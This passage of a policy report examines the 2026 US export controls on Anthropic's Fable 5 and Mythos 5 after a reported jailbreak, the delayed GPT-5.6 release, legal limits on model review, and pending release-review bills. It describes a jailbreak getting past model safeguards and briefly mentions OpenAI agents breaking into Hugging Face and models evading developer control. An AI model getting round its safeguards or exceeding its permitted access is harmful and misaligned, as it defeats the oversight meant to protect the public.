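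Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same problem. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose to show Moussouris the report, so this evidence is not entirely independent. But the administration's case is harder to assess because Lutnick's letter gave no specifics.

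Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but the same technique might also have worked on harder tasks that only Fable 5 could manage. The company has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily people can discover them. A request to fix bugs is easy to discover but, on Anthropic's evidence, added almost no ability beyond existing tools. The parties could reasonably have disagreed about how many other tasks it worked for, and further testing before the recall might have settled that.

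Kessler told Congress that the directive was based on the government's own evaluation, not a phone call, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. But Lutnick's letter came only about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which leaves little time for testing. Transformer also notes that neither officials nor developers have any legal duty to heed CAISI.

Officials may have had a second reason for the directive, which Semafor links to a suspicion that a group tied to China had gained access to Mythos. Several weeks earlier, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive the model, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, say that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of Chinese ties, and that the NSA was urging emergency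 export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

This could explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5 and cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, but it is a weaker reason for taking Fable 5 away from the general public. A milder measure had also worked before. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked.

The two sides already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on barring its models from use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the June directive.

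Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, developers could hardly release anything. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, which supports this argument. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

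### The terms of the return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Later talks were more practical. Anthropic tried to show that it had already solved the problem, CAISI and the NSA judged its changes insufficient, and the company made more. The agency heads then gradually agreed. CAISI therefore influenced how the ban ended, but its role in imposing the ban is uncertain.

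The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Fable 5 remained banned until 30 June, when he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and it returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before they began.

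Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes those requests to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The company also made four commitments:

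- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- Anthropic will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
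- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

These commitments were probably among the conditions for the models' return. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentions a promise to cooperate on standards and releases just before he relaxes the controls. Anthropic, however, presents the commitments partly as a continuation of earlier work.

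### The GPT-5.6 delay

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 24 June Altman told staff that the company would release the model first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, The Information reported. The request came from the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

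OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on 26 June, though it had intended to open the model to everyone that day. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. In a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

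On 7 July the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The next day, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, 13 days later than planned. Altman, who had called the limited preview "bad news", told CNBC that the process had been very productive.

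### The unpublished framework

In early August, an official confirmed that the framework required by section 3 was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House did not plan to publish the text, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The word "baffling" comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules.

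Public knowledge of the framework comes from people familiar with the discussions. One of them told Fortune (2026) that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The government asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, would review them. The framework appears not to cover models with downloadable weights.

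Testing a nearly finished model lets reviewers examine the safeguards that customers will face. But it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the reviewers find, and it makes a delay more likely. Excluding downloadable models is harder to justify on safety grounds, since no developer can recall them after a bad review, though it does spare companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

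On 13 October the framework's text was still secret. Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1, though there is no evidence that the framework was the reason.

### Voluntary cooperation or licensing?

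Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their launches. He said participants in White House discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with a real jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, not to every new version of an existing model. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also welcomed the voluntary approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

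Some cases fit this view. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 before its spring release without any reported delay. In July, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and Forlini mentions no request to hold that model back.

Conner, by contrast, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he accepts that no single step created one. His reason is that the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A person familiar with the Fable decision made a similar point to Axios in June, predicting that companies would no longer defy the White House.

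Kessler's testimony gives Conner's argument some official support. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Neither case followed the procedure in section 3:

| | Section 3 as written | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
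| Trigger | Designation by the NSA's director | Reports from Amazon and other companies | Request from two White House offices |
| What reviewers saw | The model, if the developer agreed | Amazon's report, then the models and their revised safeguards | OpenAI's plans and the models' capabilities; little else is public |
| Timetable | Up to 30 days before partners get access | 18 days of controls, starting three days after launch | 13 days between limited and general release |
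| Decision | None required | Letters of 12, 26 and 30 June | No formal decision that the White House acknowledges |
| Sanction for going ahead | None | Civil and criminal penalties | None stated |

The government reportedly knew Fable 5's launch date, let the launch happen and intervened afterwards, using a power that predated Executive Order 14409. This counts as an order to withdraw rather than preclearance, so Sacks can fairly say that the case reveals little about how section 3 would work.

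For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence, in the ordinary sense of the word, to serve any foreigner. On 30 June, the day the requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners. The export directive no longer required this coordination.

The GPT-5.6 case is stronger evidence for Conner's view. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. The cooperation was legally voluntary, but OpenAI delayed a launch it was ready to make, only two weeks after the directive against Anthropic. GPT-5.6 was also a new version in an existing series, a kind of release Sacks had expected the order not to cover, though its cyber abilities may have been a large enough advance for the order to apply.

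Sacks's supporters could reply that the delay came from a late request made before a framework existed, and that an established process could run alongside a company's own final tests. Judging by the dates, this would shorten such delays but not always remove them. Private testing organisations received GPT-5.6 on 3 June. If the government had begun a full 30-day review then, it would have finished on 3 July, a week after the planned launch. Under section 3, only trusted partners would have received the model at that point. Sacks is right about developers that leave at least a month between nearly finishing a model and first releasing it to partners, but OpenAI had left 23 days.

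The arrangement worked much like a consent right, but without the rules that usually limit one, so "licensing" is an imperfect description. A licensing authority normally publishes its requirements, gives reasons for its decisions and allows some form of appeal. OpenAI received none of these, and the White House denied making any decision.

Conner worries that an administration could use that freedom to secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other, or to delay one company's model while letting a rival's through. He does not claim that either has happened. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could make the rules more predictable by publishing technical thresholds in an existing category of its export rules, so that every developer would know which models concern the government.

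### What the delays achieved and what they cost

The clearest safety gain from the Fable 5 case is a classifier that blocks one technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, that gain is small, because an attacker could get the same help from several other models. The new commitments may improve safety more, because government testers will see a model's safeguards earlier and a shared scale for jailbreaks could help officials tell a minor problem from an emergency. One source told Axios that the government might have avoided export controls if such a scale had existed. But Anthropic had worked closely with the administration for weeks before the directive, so it might have agreed to much of this without a shutdown.

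The benefit of the GPT-5.6 delay is harder to identify, because the public record does not show whether any of OpenAI's fixes for the jailbreaks AISI had found depended on the extra 13 days.

Both episodes may also have made developers more careful. Altman told CNBC after the launch that a company needs to be confident in its safety claims, or the world will "get uncomfortable very fast". But fear of a recall could also lead developers to keep quiet about jailbreaks or give outside researchers less access, because they have seen one reported jailbreak take a competitor's models offline within two days. Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks counteracts that incentive only as long as the company expects a measured response.

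The ban did some harm to security, because Mythos 5's users were organisations that wanted to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The approved American organisations lost the model for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that the ban also shut out allies while the administration was promoting American AI abroad through an export programme Trump had created in July 2025.

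Much of Anthropic's financial risk came from the possibility of another ban as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. A forecaster at FutureSearch estimated that the ban left the median forecast of Anthropic's valuation near $1.1 trillion but lowered the pessimistic forecast to about $627 billion. After the government lifted the controls, the pessimistic forecast recovered only to about $720 billion. These figures come from one forecaster's model, but Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face similar government actions, which could damage its reputation whatever their outcome.

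## Legal limits on holding back a model in the United States

No federal statute gives an official the job of approving AI models before release. Anthropic obeyed the June export directive and OpenAI agreed to the White House's request, so neither company obtained a court ruling on how far the government's existing powers reach. The closest test so far is Anthropic's litigation over a different measure, the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

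### The powers that already exist

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines an export as sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The second part, known as the deemed-export rule, covers foreign employees because an engineer who learns how a controlled item works can take that knowledge home. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

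The definition fits an engineer who can copy a model's weights or read its training code. A hosted model is a harder case, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and foreign customers receive only the model's answers. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing capacity over the internet is not in itself an export, since the provider ships no software or technology. The government could reply that some answers contain controlled technology, or use its separate power over services that Americans perform for foreign military-intelligence bodies. But the June directive covered every foreigner, and these options would reach only some answers or some customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) still advises companies to check every internal tool or automated agent that might give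 a foreign employee access to a controlled model. This advice is cautious, and no court has confirmed that the law requires such checks.

Export law has the least power over model weights that anyone can download, because the rules generally exempt freely available software and technology. A developer that posts its weights on a public website may therefore put them outside the Commerce Department's authority. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

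Export law also does not let the government stop an American company from serving Americans. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. American customers might therefore keep their access under a second directive of the same kind.

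A company has few legal grounds for challenging a directive. The 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge agency decisions in court as arbitrary or badly reasoned. A developer can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but courts rarely accept the second argument. Legion, the legal technology company that sued after its Canadian staff lost access to Fable 5, faces the same obstacle.

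Emergency economic powers are poorly suited to blocking a domestic release. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The act also bars the president from regulating the exchange of "informational materials", with some exceptions for items under export control. Two federal courts relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok.

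The Defense Production Act is meant mainly to help the government obtain things, not to keep them from the public. The president can require a company to fill defence orders before others and, under stricter conditions, allocate scarce materials and services. An order that took up much of a developer's computing power might delay a launch, but only as a side effect. The government's most recent threat to use the act against a developer was aimed at obtaining a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to make the company supply its model without restrictions.

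A general duty to obtain approval would need a new law. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 cites no statute for its review process, and predicts that courts would quickly block a mandatory version. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion through the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance.

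### Is releasing a model speech?

Even Congress would have to respect the First Amendment. The constitutional objection to mandatory approval has three premises:

- Giving people a model is a form of speech.
- Requiring approval first is a prior restraint, which restricts speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards.
- The danger is not serious or certain enough to justify the restraint.

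The objection fails if any one of these is false.

The main case on speech concerns encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court held that its source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, but did not extend its ruling to object code, the version that only machines normally read. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again, so the case set no binding precedent.

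Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. On this view, weights resemble object code because they control what a computer does without communicating anything to a human reader. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program for unlocking DVDs, a federal appeals court in New York treated both source code and object code as speech. It still let the government regulate what the program did, as long as the regulation served a substantial interest and didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A limit on models that can break into computer systems would have a good chance under that test, unlike a limit on models that express disfavored political opinions.

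Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the better First Amendment argument against delaying its release concerns the text they write with it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects that text, though it gives the model no speech rights of its own. A delay burdens those users only slightly while they have other good models to write with.

### Prior restraint and the safety defence

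If a court did treat a release as speech, the outcome would depend heavily on the kind of restraint. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order not to publish a piece of research, from an administrative one, such as a licensing scheme with fair procedures. They put approval of model releases in the administrative category, which courts treat more leniently.

The Supreme Court set out the necessary procedures in a film censorship case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, and to uphold a ban must go to court and prove that it is justified. The court must rule promptly. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case found that encryption licensing failed this standard because officials could delay publication indefinitely and had no clear criteria. The framework under Executive Order 14409 would have similar problems if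 it became compulsory, because its threshold is classified and its time limit is unenforceable.

The government needs a much stronger justification for a classic prior restraint. It must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, it persuaded a federal judge to temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after others published similar information.

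Both cases suggest that a safety purpose best justifies a restraint when the restraint would actually prevent the harm. If Anthropic's comparison was right and several other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, the ban would have been hard to defend as a classic prior restraint. The government could much more easily defend restraining the first model to give amateurs a workable plan for a pathogen. Most releases fall between these two examples, with a small and disputed chance of very great harm, and the old test offers little guidance on them.

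### Licensing like drugs or aircraft

Americans already accept that a company needs permission to sell a new drug or airliner, and Mark and Scher use these systems as patterns for regulating AI. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory work through human trials to sale, and monitors it afterwards. A nuclear plant needs a construction permit and a separate operating licence. An AI regulator could similarly approve a training run, then a hosted service, then publication of the weights, and require defences against theft at each stage.

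The legal argument for such a system is that it regulates a product based on what it can do. A developer would know the requirements in advance and could submit evidence and appeal a refusal. Mark and Scher also see little difficulty with due process if the statute specifies what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

People use AI models, unlike drugs or aircraft, to write, argue and look for information. A regulator that can refuse a model for being dangerous may be tempted to refuse one for its political content, and it can be hard to tell which reason the regulator acted on when it keeps its tests secret. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, also concede that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. If Congress let the agency skip steps to keep up, it would remove some of the safeguards that make licensing lawful.

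A statute limited to measurable dangers, with published criteria, a deadline and quick access to a court, would probably survive a legal challenge. The government's present methods have none of these features, but they are harder to challenge because officials can describe them as requests.

### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission had no power to ban anything, but its letters mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited a distributor to see what he had done about the lists. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship.

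The Supreme Court applied the principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's violations if the insurer stopped doing business with the group. The Court ruled unanimously that this would be unlawful if true. A court has to decide whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Relevant factors include the official's tone and power over the company, any mention of consequences, and how the company understood the message.

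The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 soon after the directive against Anthropic, when the government's power over developers was plain. But there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. The rule also protects only speech, so OpenAI would first have had to persuade a court that releasing GPT-5.6 was speech. A customer would struggle to sue in OpenAI's place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue because they hadn't shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts.

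### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic had supplied defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

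On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

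National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how the statutes differ. The courts also disagreed about the Constitution:

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
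| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished criticism | The government acted over a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic deserved a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |

The D.C. Circuit majority held that a company "manipulates" a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. It accepted that Anthropic meant well but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. She said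 the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that the same reading could cover a supplier that merely sends software updates.

On free speech, both courts relied on the timing of events. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had still included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. The majority concluded that only the failed negotiations could explain the change. The San Francisco court had already noted that the restrictions were old too. They had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. That court saw the public argument as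 the new element.

Anthropic refused the contract term and made its public statement at the same time, so the dates alone don't show which one the government was reacting to. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues, with some caveats, that refusing a contract term is not speech even when the refusal is principled, which supports the D.C. Circuit. But a contract dispute explains only why the department would stop buying from Anthropic, not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work, or why a senior official emailed Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". The government also conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

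Both rulings stand for now. The San Francisco court issued a permanent injunction against the actions challenged there, but the Defense Department may still bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

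### What a reviewer might ask for

Neither procurement statute can stop a public release. Critics worry about the case because the department used threats to make a developer drop two restrictions that the developer considered safety measures. An official who could also hold back the developer's next model would have a stronger threat, and could demand contract terms, political favours or access for particular customers in return for approval.

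The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) warns that developers who release a model without government approval may expect legal and financial retaliation. It adds that some developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

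The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defends the department. It argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not become part of military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, but it does not justify a release reviewer using the public's access to a model as leverage in a military contract.

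No public record shows that officials made such a demand over Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's published commitments after the Fable ban all concern testing and security. But a developer that did receive one might well give in rather than sue. Anthropic needed 17 days to win its first injunction against the designation, almost as long as the export ban lasted, and the case was still going on eight months after it sued. HSF Kramer suggests that such companies may get faster and better results by negotiating than by suing.

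## Laws and bills for statutory review of releases and training

The European Union has a law in force that lets a regulator order a frontier model off the market. The United States has only bills and proposals, but some would go further and let officials stop a training run.

Five American designs are detailed enough to compare. In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which combines licensed private inspectors with emergency powers for the commerce secretary. The other three designs come from outside Congress. Sexton's memo for Third Way calls for compulsory vetting.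 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make testing compulsory but leave the decision to the developer. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines principles for a law that would also slow development.

| Design | Trigger | What the reviewer sees | Timetable | Decision | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Documents on request; the model itself if the Commission evaluates it | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; no wait before release | Commission may require fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
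| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Code, training data and weights on request | No deadline for the test | A report, with no pass mark | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations; an order also needs an imminent catastrophic risk | Incident and audit reports; private verifiers see unredacted records | No wait before release; orders last up to 45 days, then 90 | Commerce secretary may suspend training, release or internal use | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order; prison if wilful |
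| Third Way | Release of a model above a threshold of training and capability | A full evaluation, with classified input | Time-limited, length open | A model that fails may not be released | Left open |
| OpenAI | Release of one of the most capable models | The model and its safeguards | Fixed by statute, length open | Findings and recommendations | Penalties for ignoring the duties, amount open |
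| Amodei | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Test results, plus evaluators inside the company | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next | Regulator may block any of the three | Compulsory compliance, penalty open |

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the two American bills. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan a large run's computing power in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends.

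Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to document how it trained and tested its model, and to give the AI Office this documentation on request. Article 55 also requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Act does not require a developer to file test results before release or to wait for a reply.

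Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if they act in good faith and send an interim report first. OpenAI and several other American developers have signed, but Meta declined to in July 2025. Even a signatory's full report may therefore reach the AI Office three weeks after customers start using the model.

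The Commission's enforcement powers, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, work mainly after release. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to the source code if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine, which could reach €600 million for a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

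The EU therefore requires developers to notify it and keeps the power to order a model withdrawn. It is unclear how far the rules cover work inside the company. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the rules cover an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

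### Who may block a release

OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to let CAISI test their most capable models before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and computing power. CAISI could recommend improvements but not block a release. The developer would then make its own decision, publish the findings and explain its response. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper".

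Publication restrains a developer only if customers, investors or legislators react to it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite AISI's findings on supply-chain attacks. The blueprint would have required OpenAI to explain that choice but would still have allowed it. Zvi Mowshowitz complains more generally in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already commission outside tests and that nothing forces them to act on the results.

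Sexton would bar developers from releasing a model that fails review. This is a consent right, although Sexton denies wanting a standing government veto and asks for refusals to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. Sexton also recognises that a president could misuse the power, so one of the memo's two options has licensed private companies vet models instead of CAISI.

The FRONTIER Act also uses such companies, but in a weaker role. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, each of the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. Nobody would have to approve a model before release, which Sexton considers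 the bill's main gap.

The companies that verifiers inspect also pay them, which favours leniency. But the government could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had cleared turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This favours caution, and perhaps long lists of minor warnings. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, praises the bill for holding them accountable. However, the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, so losing the licence would be almost the only penalty for carelessness.

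Fathom wants the government to have tools for closing safety gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill's definitions may already allow some of this. They define an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Read literally, this covers a present risk even if the disaster itself is not close, though a court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

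Anthropic's position has shifted. In June Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks. In October the company circulated a draft bill that would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft used the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act but covered only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill. Six weeks later Amodei's essay proposed letting regulators block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, a broader power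 than the company's draft contained.

Other members of Congress favour giving the government direct power to block AI products. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the homeland security secretary order companies to throttle, suspend or shut down AI products. It also cites a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the government block unsafe releases. Congress would have to write an exception to enact both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, because the FRONTIER Act makes the commerce secretary's emergency order the only lawful way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

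None of these bills is law. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### When the reviewer runs out of time

OpenAI proposes letting a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI does not finish testing it within the statutory period, whether for lack of staff, hardware or any other reason. Whether testing is finished before release would then depend on Congress paying for enough testers.

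The blueprint's second safeguard for developers is that the duty to be tested would start only once CAISI was ready. A law written this way would need to specify who decides when CAISI is ready, or the duty might never begin. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, almost seven times its 2026 budget.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no deadline for review. It bars a company from offering an advanced system outside its own custody unless the company is participating in the programme and has supplied whatever the energy secretary has requested. The bill does not define "participating". If it means enrolling, a developer could release a model the day after signing up. If it means completing the tests, a slow department could hold back a model indefinitely without refusing it. The secretary could also delay a release by requesting more data.

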